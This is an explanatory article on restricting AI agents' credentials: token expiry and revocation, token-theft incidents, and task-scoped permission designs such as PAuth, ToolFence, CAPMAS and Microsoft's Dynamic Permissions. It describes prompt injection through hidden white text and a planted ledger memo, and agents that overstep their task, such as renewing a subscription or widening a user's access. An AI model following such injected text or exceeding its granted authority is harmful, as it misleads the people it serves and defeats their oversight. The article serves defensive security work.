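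Artis applies the same figures to a company with 100 agents running at once and 1,000 rounds of tasks a day, and calculates 21,666 agent-hours a day in which a stolen token would work for a finished task. The multiplication is right, but 1,000 two-minute rounds take 2,000 minutes, and a day has only 1,440. Working back to back, the 100 agents could complete 720 rounds, which gives 15,600 agent-hours. At any moment, the company would have about 650 tokens still valid after their tasks had ended, alongside the 100 in use. The corrected figure still supports Artis's argument for ending the credential with the task.

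A shorter lifetime reduces the time a token stays valid after its task ends but doesn't eliminate it. Artis proposes a default of five minutes, which leaves three minutes after a two-minute task. To avoid this, the harness has to report that the task is over, and the company has to revoke the token, canceling it before it expires.

How soon a revocation takes effect depends on how the ledger checks tokens. Many services check them offline, verifying the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. This is fast and works even when the authorization server is down, but the ledger can't detect that a token has been revoked. If an administrator revokes a five-minute token just after the broker issues it, a ledger that checks offline will accept it for almost five more minutes. At ten calls a second, that is up to 3,000 calls. If revocations come at random moments in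 a token's life, the average is about 1,500.

The ledger could check each token with the authorization server on every call. Revocation would then take effect at once, but 100 agents each making ten calls a second would produce 1,000 queries a second. Caching each answer for 30 seconds would reduce the load, but a revoked token could then keep working for up to 30 seconds. Alternatively, the authorization server could notify services when it revokes a token. Artis's design calls for these notices to arrive in under 30 seconds, which still leaves an agent time to make up to 300 calls.

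WorkOS documents that revoking an agent's session invalidates its refresh token, every access token issued under it, and any further sessions the agent started from it. But WorkOS signs agent access tokens the same way as user tokens, so that customers can verify them with their existing code. If that code verifies tokens without contacting WorkOS, it will presumably keep accepting a revoked access token until the token expires. The refresh token doesn't have this problem, because the harness has to present it to WorkOS, which has a record of the revocation.

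Shorter token lifetimes require more renewals and make agents more dependent on the authorization server. A thousand agents with five-minute tokens need about 200 renewals a minute, and with one-minute tokens they need 1,000. If the server goes down for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token will stop, perhaps halfway through a set of changes. WorkOS sees no advantage in long-lived access tokens when renewal adds little overhead. That is reasonable for a read-only task like Priya's, where an interruption does little harm, but a company whose agents move stock between warehouses might accept a few more minutes of exposure to reduce the number of half-finished transfers.

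### Stopping a run and revoking its authority

At 09:12 someone in security notices that Priya's agent is reading suppliers' bank details, which she didn't ask it to do, and presses a stop button. The harness shuts down and the model receives no more prompts, but the ledger token is still valid until 09:15. If the agent had passed work to a reporting service, that service may have its own token from a separate exchange and may keep working. The stop button also doesn't stop a thief who has a usable copy of a token.

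Suppose the security team instead revokes the agent's tokens and leaves the harness running. An export that the ledger accepted at 09:11 may continue, because the ledger checked the token when the job started. An email already in the mail system's queue still goes out. The harness may also use its task token to request a replacement for the revoked ledger token. This is why OpenAI treats stopping execution and revoking authority as separate operations and advises companies to prepare for both.

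If the broker stops issuing credentials first, a running harness can't replace the tokens that the security team cancels. The team can then end the run, revoke any outstanding credentials and check the services that the agent reached. OpenAI includes this last check because tokens and delegated work can outlive the task. It also asks investigators to separate blocked attempts from completed changes, since only the changes need repair.

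How narrowly a company can revoke access depends on its software. Artis calls for four levels: a single token, every token an agent holds, every token for a task, and every token in a chain of delegation. WorkOS can revoke one agent session, which would stop Priya's reconciliation without affecting her colleagues' agents. An administrator can also delete the agent's record for one user in one organisation, which, according to WorkOS's *AgentInstance* documentation, deletes its sessions and invalidates their refresh tokens. Revoking the session first looks safer, because WorkOS documents that operation as invalidating the access tokens too.

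Workday sells personnel and finance software. Its *FAQ* on agent security, last updated in October 2026, acknowledges that an attacker with a stolen token could replay requests until the token expires. Workday can't detect the theft for its customers, and it tells those who suspect one to disable the affected OAuth client. A client is a whole program rather than one person's session, so if Priya's agent shared a client with the rest of the finance department, disabling it would stop everyone's agents.

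### The Salesloft Drift theft and later cases

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens that connected it to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes how attackers obtained these tokens and used them to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The exports began on 8 August 2025 and continued until at least 18 August. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Because the tokens were genuine, the attackers didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's own software.

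On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift. By then the stolen tokens had worked for at least ten days, which is 2,880 times the life of a five-minute token. Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations (The Hacker News, 2025). The attackers may have had the tokens for much longer. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, dates their access to Salesloft's development platform to between March and June.

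Customers learned about the theft slowly. On 20 August, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but according to Krebs on Security (2025) its notice didn't indicate that anyone had stolen tokens. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. By 28 August, Larsen and colleagues had confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised.

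Cybernews' *Massive attack hits Salesforce users* quotes Cory Michal, security chief at the software firm AppOmni, as saying that OAuth tokens, unlike user sessions, "often don't expire". Shorter-lived access tokens alone might not have prevented much here, because the thieves also had refresh tokens, which they could use to get new access tokens. The authorization server would have had to require something the thieves lacked, such as a private key, before renewing access. If Salesloft had stored the keys beside the tokens, the thieves could well have taken both, so the keys would have needed to be in hardware that doesn't release them.

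Tying the tokens to an employee's session wouldn't have suited Drift either, because a chatbot on a public website has to work when no employee is logged in. The design fits Priya's reconciliation much better.

A case from 2026 is closer to her situation, because the stolen token belonged to one employee. Context.ai, a small AI company, offered an office suite whose agents could act in users' other applications. In its *Security Update* (2026), the company reports that an intruder entered its cloud systems in March and probably took some users' OAuth tokens. One user worked at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, and had connected a work account to the suite and granted "Allow All" permissions. The intruder appears to have used that user's token to reach Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the intruder went from the employee's Workspace account to their Vercel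 account, and from there to some customers' stored settings. Such settings can include passwords and keys, and Vercel told the affected customers to replace theirs.

Context.ai found the intrusion in March, hired investigators and shut down the entire product, but didn't learn until April that the intruder had probably taken tokens. Shutting down the servers stopped the agents, but it didn't end the access users had granted through Google, because a Google grant remains valid after the program that requested it is gone. A five-minute token tied to a key on those servers would have been of little use to anyone after the shutdown.

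On the day that Vercel closed its case, attackers broke into OpenCode Console, a web platform where developers store API keys for AI services. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that some users found charges of more than $1,000. The breach affected 1.4% of Console's users, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, and Anthropic and Google blocked keys that they believed the attackers had. OpenCode told affected users to revoke and replace their keys by hand. Expiring credentials would have made some of that work unnecessary.

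### A misled agent with a valid token

In all these thefts, someone used a credential outside the program it was meant for. Priya's supplier, whose statement contains the line of white type, doesn't need to steal a credential. If the model follows the instruction in that line at 09:11 and no rule stops the resulting call, the harness obtains a token from the broker and signs a proof with the correct key. The payment system then confirms that the token has four minutes left, the proof matches and Priya is still employed.

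Shortening the token's life to one minute would make no difference, because an approval takes only one call. Moving the key into special hardware wouldn't help either, because the rightful program is the one signing. Checking with the authorization server on every call would only catch a revoked token, and nobody would have had a reason to revoke this one.

In Silverlock's own example, a reconciliation agent reads a ledger memo containing an attacker's instruction to attach the full account history to a support case at an outside payment processor, and tries to follow it. The agent's token is minutes old and tied to a key in the harness, but neither limit blocks the call, and the task's original permissions include opening support cases. The harness refuses the call only because a separate rule removed the agent's access to the processor when protected data arrived.

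The broker can still help by limiting what a credential permits, rather than how long it lasts. If it refuses to issue any token with "payments.approve" for a reconciliation, the instruction in the white text fails at 09:11 even though the key, the proof and the expiry time are all valid.

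## What it means to limit a token to a task

A broker can limit an agent only as finely as its credentials allow. OpenAI and Silverlock both want credentials that cover one task. For Priya's agent, that could be as broad as permission to use the ledger or as narrow as permission to send one particular message to particular people. The table lists four limits a company could set for her reconciliation, from broadest to narrowest.

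| Limit | Ledger token | Mail token |
|---|---|---|
| A service | Do anything Priya can do in the ledger | Do anything Priya can do with her mail |
| A kind of action | Read any entry | Send any message |
| An action on a named resource | Read the March supplier entries | Send messages to the finance team's list |
| An action with fixed arguments | Run one query for the dates and amounts of the March supplier entries | Send one message, with this exact text, to that list |

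If the token is limited only to the ledger, an agent that misreads a statement could overwrite entries, because Priya, the user who started it, has permission to do so. A read-only token prevents this but exposes every supplier's history. Limiting the token to the March entries blocks access to the rest. For mail, the only way to keep suppliers' bank details out of the team's summary would be to fix the email's arguments, including its text, but nobody can fix the text before the agent has written it.

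### From scopes to detailed requests

Ordinary OAuth scopes such as "ledger.read" and "mail.send" specify only the kind of action. A company could define a narrower scope such as "ledger.read.suppliers.2026-03". But a company with 400 suppliers would need 9,600 scopes a year to cover reading and writing separately for each supplier's entries in each month, and none of them would limit an amount.

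Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, an IETF standard from 2023, add a field called "authorization_details", which holds a structured description of the access that a program wants. For Priya's task it might contain:

```
[
  {
    "type": "supplier_ledger",
    "locations": ["https://ledger.example.com/entries"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "suppliers-2026-03"
  },
  {
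    "type": "team_mail",
    "actions": ["send"],
    "recipients": ["finance-team@example.com"]
  }
]
```

The standard defines some common fields, including "locations", "actions" and "identifier". The developers of each service define the rest, such as "recipients" here. In the standard's own example, a program requests an action with fixed arguments, a payment of €123.50 to Merchant A at a given account number. The authorization server shows the user these details, and the payment service must then enforce them.

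The permissions in one object cover every combination of its values. If the harness lists both reading and writing, and both entries and comments, in one object, the token will also let it write entries. To read entries but write only comments, the harness has to send two objects.

The standard has no general method for deciding which of two requests is broader. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. When the harness exchanges a task token for narrower ones, the broker therefore needs separate comparison rules for the ledger and for mail. A company gets fine-grained limits only where a service's developers have defined them and the service checks them.

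### Deriving permission from the task

Exact details help only if someone knows them before the task starts. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that these details are often not known in advance when an agent does the task. They distinguish an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, which is an operator with its arguments, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". OAuth scopes grant operators, so when a user asks an agent to make that transfer, the bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, and approval covers any amount to any recipient.

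Sharma and colleagues don't think finer scopes can close this gap. Each added argument multiplies the number of scopes, and a limit of $500 would still let the agent send $499 when the user had said $100. Some values also don't exist until the work is under way, so nobody can write a scope in advance for "a quarter of my Citi balance". They say RFC 9396 has the same problem and amounts to asking the user to confirm every call. This is a little too strong, because one request can list several payments for the user to approve together, but their objection holds for values the agent has to look up or calculate.

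Their system, PAuth, treats the task itself as the authorization. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent sends it to both banks. The payment then goes through these steps:

1. A language model on Chase's server translates the task into a short program. It works from the signed text and descriptions of the available tools, with no outside data that could contain an injected instruction. If the program breaks a fixed grammar, the model gets up to two more attempts. After that, Chase authorizes nothing without asking the user.
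2. Ordinary software extracts the parts of the program that determine the transfer. These are the recipient, the amount as a formula (the balance divided by four) and the condition that the balance is over $1,000. Sharma and colleagues call this extract a natural-language slice.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records both the number and the call that produced it.
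4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, divides it by four, and compares the amount and recipient with those in the call.

A transfer of $301, or of $300 to someone else, fails the comparison, and Chase asks the user about that payment. No language model takes part after step 1, so a malicious web page can mislead the agent but can't change what Chase accepts.

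### What the PAuth experiments tested

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, office work, travel and shopping. Most came from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents use simulated tools. For each task, they replayed the correct calls and then sent wrong ones that changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 wrong calls by referring them to the user.

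With the tasks' original wording, PAuth let the correct calls through without asking the user for 71 of the 100 tasks. The other 29 were vague or pointed to information elsewhere. After the researchers filled in the missing details, PAuth let the correct calls through for all 100. The results were the same on OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent program, with a separate server for each group of tasks. GPT-4.1 translated the tasks into programs, and three other models also produced correct programs on the subsets they were tested on. Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average. Asking the user to confirm every call would have been tedious, since 44 of the tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five.

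The rewording is important. One original task asks the agent to "check and update" next month's rent payment without giving an amount. The reworded version names the scheduled payment and sets it to 1,200. Sharma and colleagues suggest that in real use the agent could look up such details, highlight them in a rewritten task and ask the user to sign it. But a misled agent could insert an attacker's account number, and only the user's review would catch it. Sharma and colleagues assume that the user reviews the task carefully.

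The researchers also argue that a mistranslation would almost always cause an unnecessary question rather than a wrongful payment, because a faulty rule would have to match the wrong call's values by chance. This argument doesn't cover translations that leave out a condition. In one shopping task, the agent must buy the cheapest product under $80, or nothing if there isn't one. If the translation left out the $80 limit, the bank could accept payment for a $95 product without any chance match. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors, but most of those tasks were clear and self-contained.

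PAuth suits payments better than Priya's email. It treats any text that a model writes as unpredictable, so Priya would have to approve the summary before the mail system sent it. One approval is reasonable, but an agent that wrote to 50 suppliers would need 50. Every service also receives the full text of the task. Inside one company this may not matter much, but a customer may not want a bank to read everything they have asked an agent to do.

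### ToolFence and CAPMAS

The November survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) classifies recent designs by what they control. ToolFence checks calls and their arguments, while CAPMAS puts limits in the credential. Both derive permissions from the user's request without requiring every service to interpret it.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) places the check between the agent and its tools. A separate model, which receives only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions, lists the calls the task needs. For each sensitive argument, the list gives either the exact value from the request or the place where the agent must find it, such as a particular bill. It also states how many times the agent may make each call. If the user asked for one $100 payment to BillPay, ordinary software refuses the same payment to anyone else and a second payment to BillPay.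 If the agent needs a call that isn't on the list, another isolated model decides whether to add it.

With Alibaba's Qwen3-max as the agent's model, attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 21.2% of the time without a defence and never with ToolFence. The agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks with ToolFence as without it (64.3% compared with 66.3%). ToolFence did worse on AgentLAB, where attacks build up over many steps. It reduced the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%, which is far too high for an agent that can make payments.

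Tying an argument to its source also works only if the source is genuine. If Priya asked an agent to pay the account named on a fraudster's invoice, ToolFence would allow payment only to that account.

In *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026), the company's identity server chooses the permissions. A small model compares the request with a description of every permission and selects the closest matches, up to a fixed number, from those the user holds. The server puts these in a token that agents can restrict further without contacting the server, but can't expand. In tests with catalogues of up to about 3,100 permissions, the model found every permission needed for about 91% of requests; in the rest, the agent would lack something it needed. The model also removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that an agent with all the user's access would have had. CAPMAS mostly limits kinds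 of action, so the server might let Priya's agent read the whole ledger rather than only March.

Fixed arguments don't limit the total by themselves. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. The same can happen if a purchase goes through, the confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again. The company needs a shared record that reserves the purchase before any agent makes it. ToolFence does this by reserving one permitted use before each call and keeping it reserved if the outcome is unknown.

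### Templates and permissions that only shrink

In Silverlock's design, permissions come from a task template that someone at the company writes in advance, not from Priya's sentence. A reconciliation template, for example, might allow reading three named tables and posting to one channel. Every run of a task uses the same template, so the company needs only one policy for each kind of task. When a run starts, the access system reduces the template to what the user and the agent service may do, and the agent can't expand those permissions.

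Whoever writes a template also chooses how the agent will do the work. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that processes records locally with one that sends a larger set to an outside analysis service. The second agent exposes more data than the task requires, but removing unused permissions from its template wouldn't fix this, because the agent may need every permission it has.

Silverlock adds a rule called the Trust Ratchet. The template's policy lists events, such as reading protected data, that remove permissions for the rest of the run. Nobody can restore those permissions during that run, even by approving a request. A new task can have them, but if it receives the protected data, it normally starts under the same restrictions.

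This rule is what stops the malicious ledger memo in his reconciliation example. Each night, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. A run goes as follows:

1. At the start, the agent may fetch the processor's report, read the two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post one summary to the finance channel.
2. The agent requests the report. The policy classes it as protected, so the harness holds it back from the model and starts removing access to the processor, including support cases. The network closes any connections that the new limits forbid.
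3. Once every component has confirmed the change, the harness releases the report. If any confirmation is missing, the report stays blocked. The agent can now read only the two ledgers and post the summary.
4. The agent reads the memo and tries to open a support case, and the harness refuses. If the agent tries to connect to the processor directly, the network refuses that too.
5. The agent submits its result to a trusted component, which checks and stores it and returns an identifier. The posting tool accepts only that identifier. The summary can contain a status and numerical totals, but no free text in which to hide account details.

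The agent can give up its access to the processor because it already has the report. If it later found a discrepancy in the ledgers and needed to ask the processor about it, the company would have to authorize a new task. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will block some harmless work, and proposes reviewing the refusals to improve future templates. He also warns that the design can't prevent leaks through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, or through a summary format that allows too much information.

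Priya's request is harder to fit into such a template because her team wants the differences explained in words. The company could restrict the email to her team, but the explanation could still contain suppliers' bank details.

### Google's run-time judgement

A template's author has to anticipate what the agent will need. Google's alternative makes more of the decisions during the work. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a system that evaluates each action on each resource, for employees as well as agents. Fixed rules set a minimum level of protection. On top of them, a "reasoning engine" bases its decision on who is acting, what they are working on, how sensitive the data is and what they have done recently. It can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as requiring a reason, a manager's approval or a touch of a security key.

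Running a large model on every request would be too slow, so AI reads personnel and project records in advance to work out what each person is assigned to, and classifies documents by sensitivity. A fast check then applies rules to the stored results. Slower analysis looks for patterns over many actions, such as a person opening 500% more files than their colleagues. This can lead to a containment, which cuts off some or all of that person's access.

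In their example, an agent called SalesGenie has permission to read sales reports but tries to query a confidential strategy document. The older application-level check allows the query. The new system finds that the employee who prompted the agent works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast, and that only the strategy and finance teams normally use the document. Because a policy requires a relevant work assignment for data this sensitive, the employee must confirm that they intended the request and get approval from the team that owns the data. If the employee fails these challenges and the slower analysis finds signs of data theft, the system cuts off access, usually without waiting for a person to decide.

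In this example, a fixed rule triggers the challenge. AI supplies the facts that the rule uses, such as the document's sensitivity, and an error in those facts could lead to the wrong decision even if the rule is sound.

Google has published little evidence of how well this works. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *Going Beyond Zero*, report that early internal prototypes and deployments improved the detection of access abuse, but give no figures. They keep fixed rules in the design because a fully dynamic system would be hard to verify. InfoQ's September news report, *Beyond Zero*, quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational" and notes that Google hasn't built all the components.

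### A fixed envelope or a judge

Silverlock agrees with Valente and Zalewski of Google that permission to open an application shouldn't by itself permit every action inside it. But Silverlock would focus on reducing the number of possible actions so that there is less to judge, while Valente and Zalewski would focus on judging each action with more information.

The best argument for a fixed envelope is that an administrator can test it before the agent runs. In the reconciliation example, a tester can try to open a support case after the protected read and should be refused every time, whatever text a ledger memo contains. The main weakness is that an envelope can't distinguish good from bad uses of a permitted action. If Priya's agent is allowed to email her team, it can also email them a false summary. A company may also make its envelopes too wide because narrow ones block legitimate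 work and lead to complaints.

Run-time judgement can catch misuse of permissions that a person or agent legitimately holds. Valente and Zalewski describe an attacker who buys a contractor's stolen credentials and starts opening documents unrelated to the contractor's work. Even if some of those documents are on a permitted list, the mismatch with the contractor's assignment can trigger a challenge. But these judgements can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. InfoQ reports that practitioners worry probabilistic access decisions are harder to test and audit. Silverlock adds that the text an attacker uses to mislead the agent can also influence a system's estimate of intent. A new agent on a one-off task also has little history to compare with.

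Companies can use both approaches, which Silverlock describes as compatible. The safest combination seems to be a fixed set of permission limits plus a judge that can refuse an action or ask a person, but can't add permissions. An attacker who fooled the judge would still be held to the fixed limits. ToolFence is riskier because it lets a model add missing calls, although it keeps that model away from untrusted content. OpenAI's guide similarly allows a review model to recommend escalation, but says the model should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

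### The subscription renewal

OpenAI's invoice agent, which tries to renew a lapsing document-signing subscription, shows how hard it can be to define the limits of a task. Its task is to process approved invoices. Every component may permit the payment, but the renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and the task didn't include entering into one.

A token limited to the payment service, or even to making payments, would still allow the renewal. Naming permitted vendors wouldn't help if the company already buys from the vendor, and a $500 cap wouldn't stop a $300 renewal. The token or the payment tool has to tie each payment to an approved invoice. The company could borrow the idea behind Silverlock's posting tool and have the payment tool accept only an invoice's identifier, then take the payee and amount from the approved record. Without an approved invoice for the renewal, the agent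 would have no identifier to submit.

PAuth would probably stop the renewal too if the user had asked the agent to pay the approved invoices. If the user had asked it to "keep invoice processing running", the translation might or might not permit the renewal, and Sharma and colleagues treat such ambiguity as out of scope. The Trust Ratchet targets data leaks, so it would help only if its policy removed the payment permission. A system like Google's might not flag a modest payment to a familiar vendor.

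Even the link to an invoice can fail if the vendor sends a renewal notice that looks like an ordinary bill and an employee approves it without reading it. But in that case a person has still approved the new commitment. OpenAI wants that decision to go through a separate approval outside the agent's control.

A permitted purchase can also give an agent new powers. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one read-only cloud computer. The price, payment and receipt are all in order, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. Zhu and Wang propose quarantining any resource an agent acquires until software has checked what the resource can do. In their tests, a reference version of these rules accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones.

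### A stated purpose

Suppose the company adds a line to the invoice agent's token:

```
"purpose": "process approved invoices"
```

The payment system can use the token's signature to confirm that nobody has changed these words since the broker issued them. But the signature doesn't help it decide whether renewing the document-signing subscription counts as processing invoices. If the payment system checks only the scope and the amount, it will approve the renewal regardless of the purpose stated in the token.

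CAPMAS also checks the purpose of a request. It puts the user's original request in the token, and each agent adds the instructions that it passes on. In Veski and colleagues' example, a user asks for the average salary of a project's developers. The personnel system has no function to calculate this, so the token has to allow the agent to read individual records. If the agent then requests the chief executive's salary, the identity server can block that request after comparing it with the user's original one. A language model makes the comparison, so the limit is only as reliable as that model, and Veski and colleagues call it a heuristic defence.

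Specific limits can also be lost when a token is issued. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The company records this correctly, but then issues a credential with general permission to send mail. When the agent writes to Bob, the mail service finds the credential valid and sends the message. This breaks the condition α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. P is the policy that the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that put it into practice. E gives everything those credentials and rules allow, and α describes the results in the policy's own terms. The condition requires all of these results to fall within ⟦P⟧, the set of things the policy permits, which doesn't include a message to Bob.

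Adding "send the summary to Alice" as a purpose would fix the credential only if the mail service, or something in front of it, compared the recipient and text with the approved ones. The invoice agent needs the same kind of check. If the payment system compares each payment's invoice number, payee and amount with an approved record, it can refuse the renewal without reading the purpose.

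## Why administrators can narrow but not widen a user's permissions

A task limit is only one of the restrictions on Priya's agent. When it uses her authority, it also can't do anything that she can't do herself. Her company can set a permission ceiling, which is the most that this agent may do whoever starts it, and can make rules for every agent in the organisation. If all four limits apply, the agent can take an action only when every one of them allows it. Its effective permissions, E, are then:

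```
E = U ∩ A ∩ O ∩ T
```

U is everything the user may do, A is the agent's ceiling, O is what the organisation lets agents do, and T is what the task allows. The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, which keeps only the actions that belong to both sets. Administrators control A, O and usually T. No choice of these can give the agent an action outside U, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Any action in E belongs to all four sets, so it belongs to U.
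2. Step 1 holds whatever A, O and T contain, so E is always a subset of U (E ⊆ U).

If an administrator removed every limit in A, O and T, E would equal U, and the agent could do exactly what its user can.

### The same agent for Priya and a colleague

Suppose the company uses one agent for both finance and personnel work, so its permission ceiling includes reading payroll records. Whoever wrote the reconciliation task also included payroll access by mistake. Priya has no access to payroll.

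| Permission | Priya (U) | Agent's ceiling (A) | Organisation policy (O) | Task (T) | Effective (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ledger.read | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ledger.write | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| payments.approve | yes | no | no | no | no |
| mail.send | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| payroll.read | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

The agent can read the ledger and send mail. It can't read payroll because Priya can't, even though administrators allowed it in three places. It also can't approve payments, although Priya can, because the administrators' limits exclude that permission, so the instruction in white type in the supplier's statement fails. Without those limits, the agent would have all four of Priya's permissions and could approve the invoice.

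Now suppose her colleague Daniel, who may only read the ledger, starts the same task. His U is {ledger.read}, so E is {ledger.read} too. The agent can compare the March entries but can't email the summary. The harness would do better to check his permissions at the start and offer to show him the result on screen than to fail at the last step. A developer who sees this failure may want to give the agent its own mail account. That would get the email sent, but the agent would then have a permission that Daniel lacks.

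### Where the four limits meet

The broker can calculate E before it issues a token and list only those permissions in the token. Alternatively, several systems can each check part of the formula. The ledger could check Priya's permissions, the harness could check the agent's ceiling and the task, and a network gateway could check the organisation's policy. A call fails if any of them rejects it, so only calls in the intersection succeed, even though no single system has all four lists.

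This works only if the agent can't bypass a check. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* quotes Nadim Abdo, who runs identity and network access at Microsoft, as saying that access controls must be outside the model, where it can't "bypass or tamper with them". A run-time judge such as Google's can be one of these checks, but the proof fails if the judge can approve actions that Priya isn't allowed to take.

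### What counts as widening

The agent's permissions can still grow. Suppose an administrator adds "ledger.write" to the task in April so that the agent can correct the errors it finds. Priya's agent gains the permission because she already has it, but Daniel's agent doesn't because he lacks it.

The administrator could also promote Daniel and give him write access to the ledger. His agent could then correct errors, but so could Daniel himself. In that case the company has changed U itself, presumably through its process for approving employee access.

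Giving the agent authority that doesn't come from the user does break the rule. If the agent can choose between Priya's token and its own account, it can do anything that either one permits. This is the union U ∪ S, where S is what the account may do. CoClaw, an internal Microsoft agent that had both its own account and a product manager's token, worked this way. An agent's account also tends to gain access over time. Microsoft's documentation describes delegated access as lasting only for a request, but describes the access of an agent with its own user identity as persistent and accumulative.

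A badly designed approval process can also give an agent more authority than its user. If Daniel's agent prepares a payment and his manager approves it in the payment system, the payment goes through on the manager's authority, and Daniel's permissions don't change. If the manager's click instead gave the agent the "payments.approve" permission, the agent would have more authority than Daniel and could perhaps approve every other payment it found.

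The right to grant permissions is especially dangerous. If the user is an IT administrator who may add people to groups, an agent with that permission could add its user to the payroll group and then read salaries. E remains a subset of U throughout, but the agent has enlarged U without any person deciding to. This can happen without an attack, as Vuppala's test of the office assistant showed.

### Macaroons, a credential that only shrinks

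Credentials that a holder can restrict but not extend are older than language-model agents. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, most of them at Google, described one such design in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats. Each caveat changes the token's signature:

```
s0 = H(K, identifier)
s1 = H(s0, "read only")
s2 = H(s1, "March 2026 only")
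```

K is a secret key that only the service has. H is a keyed hash, a calculation that is easy to perform with the key but infeasible to reverse. The token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest signature. To add a caveat, the holder hashes it using the current signature as the key, then replaces that signature with the result. The service starts from K, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the signature it received. It accepts a request only if the signatures match and the request satisfies every caveat.

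A program that receives s2 can calculate s3 and restrict the token further. It can't recover s1 from s2, so it can't remove the limit to March. Because a request must satisfy all the caveats, a new caveat can't permit anything the earlier ones forbid. The holder of a macaroon can narrow it without contacting any server, as agents can with CAPMAS tokens.

Adding a caveat to a macaroon doesn't restrict copies made earlier. If Priya's harness gives the reporting service a macaroon without the March limit and adds the caveat later, the reporting service still has the broader version, so the harness has to add the limit before handing the macaroon over. And if the macaroon allowed more than Priya may do when it was issued, adding caveats wouldn't necessarily remove the excess.

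### Microsoft's controls

Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, already applies the user's limit through delegated permissions. In an example from Microsoft's documentation for agents, Alice consents to an agent managing her calendar. The agent can then manage that calendar as Alice could, and only that calendar.

Microsoft also sets limits that a customer's administrators can't lift. Nobody can give an agent RoleManagement.ReadWrite.All, a permission that includes control over users, groups and roles. An agent also can't receive Directory.AccessAsUser.All, which would let it use the company directory with the signed-in user's full access. These limits work like another set in the intersection, and they matter most when the user is an administrator, because U is then very large. They also block one way for an agent to enlarge its user's permissions.

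Entra's application permissions do not depend on who is using the agent. An agent that draws organisation charts might have User.Read.All, which lets it read every employee's profile, whoever asks for the chart. That is harmless if every employee may see every profile. According to Microsoft's documentation, agents can hold only lower-privilege directory roles, but the permitted roles include Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which manage a whole company's mail system and document sites. An agent with either role could do far more than most of its users.

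*Secure agentic AI for your frontier transformation* (Microsoft, March 2026) described bundles of access for agents that administrators can limit to a subset of the user's permissions. Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, became generally available on 1 May, but its coverage of agents with their own credentials was still in preview (Microsoft, 2026).

A more ambitious design followed on 19 October, in the post *Agents are your newest insiders*. Microsoft presented it as a way to contain agents and continuously adapt their protection. Dynamic Permissions is the part closest to the intersection rule. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions*, Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the authority that an approved task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Organisation-wide policies prevent the agent from obtaining authority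 that its user lacks. The user's own access doesn't change.

Dynamic Agent Risk continuously rates an agent's risk, and Dynamic Conditional Access tightens the agent's limits when the rating rises. If an expense agent reads suspicious instructions and then tries something unrelated to its job, the system could remove its permission to approve expenses but let it keep reviewing them. These restrictions only remove permitted actions, so the agent stays within its user's permissions.

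Much less was available to customers a month later. In *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, Bradley (2026) examined the new pages in Entra on 17 November. He could turn on a setting for detecting and correcting excessive permissions, review the detections and define pairs of roles that nobody may hold together. The pages didn't show the full process of giving an agent permissions for an approved task. Many types of resource weren't supported, and some applications returned only "Unable to check". Bradley predicted a "complete lack of uptake" for the feature in that state.

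| Microsoft control | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated permissions | Keep an agent within its user's access | Available |
| Conditional Access for agents | Applies a company's access policies to agents | Service plans rolling out from July 2026 |
| Dynamic Permissions | Limits an agent to what an approved task needs | Announced 19 October; partial preview by 17 November |
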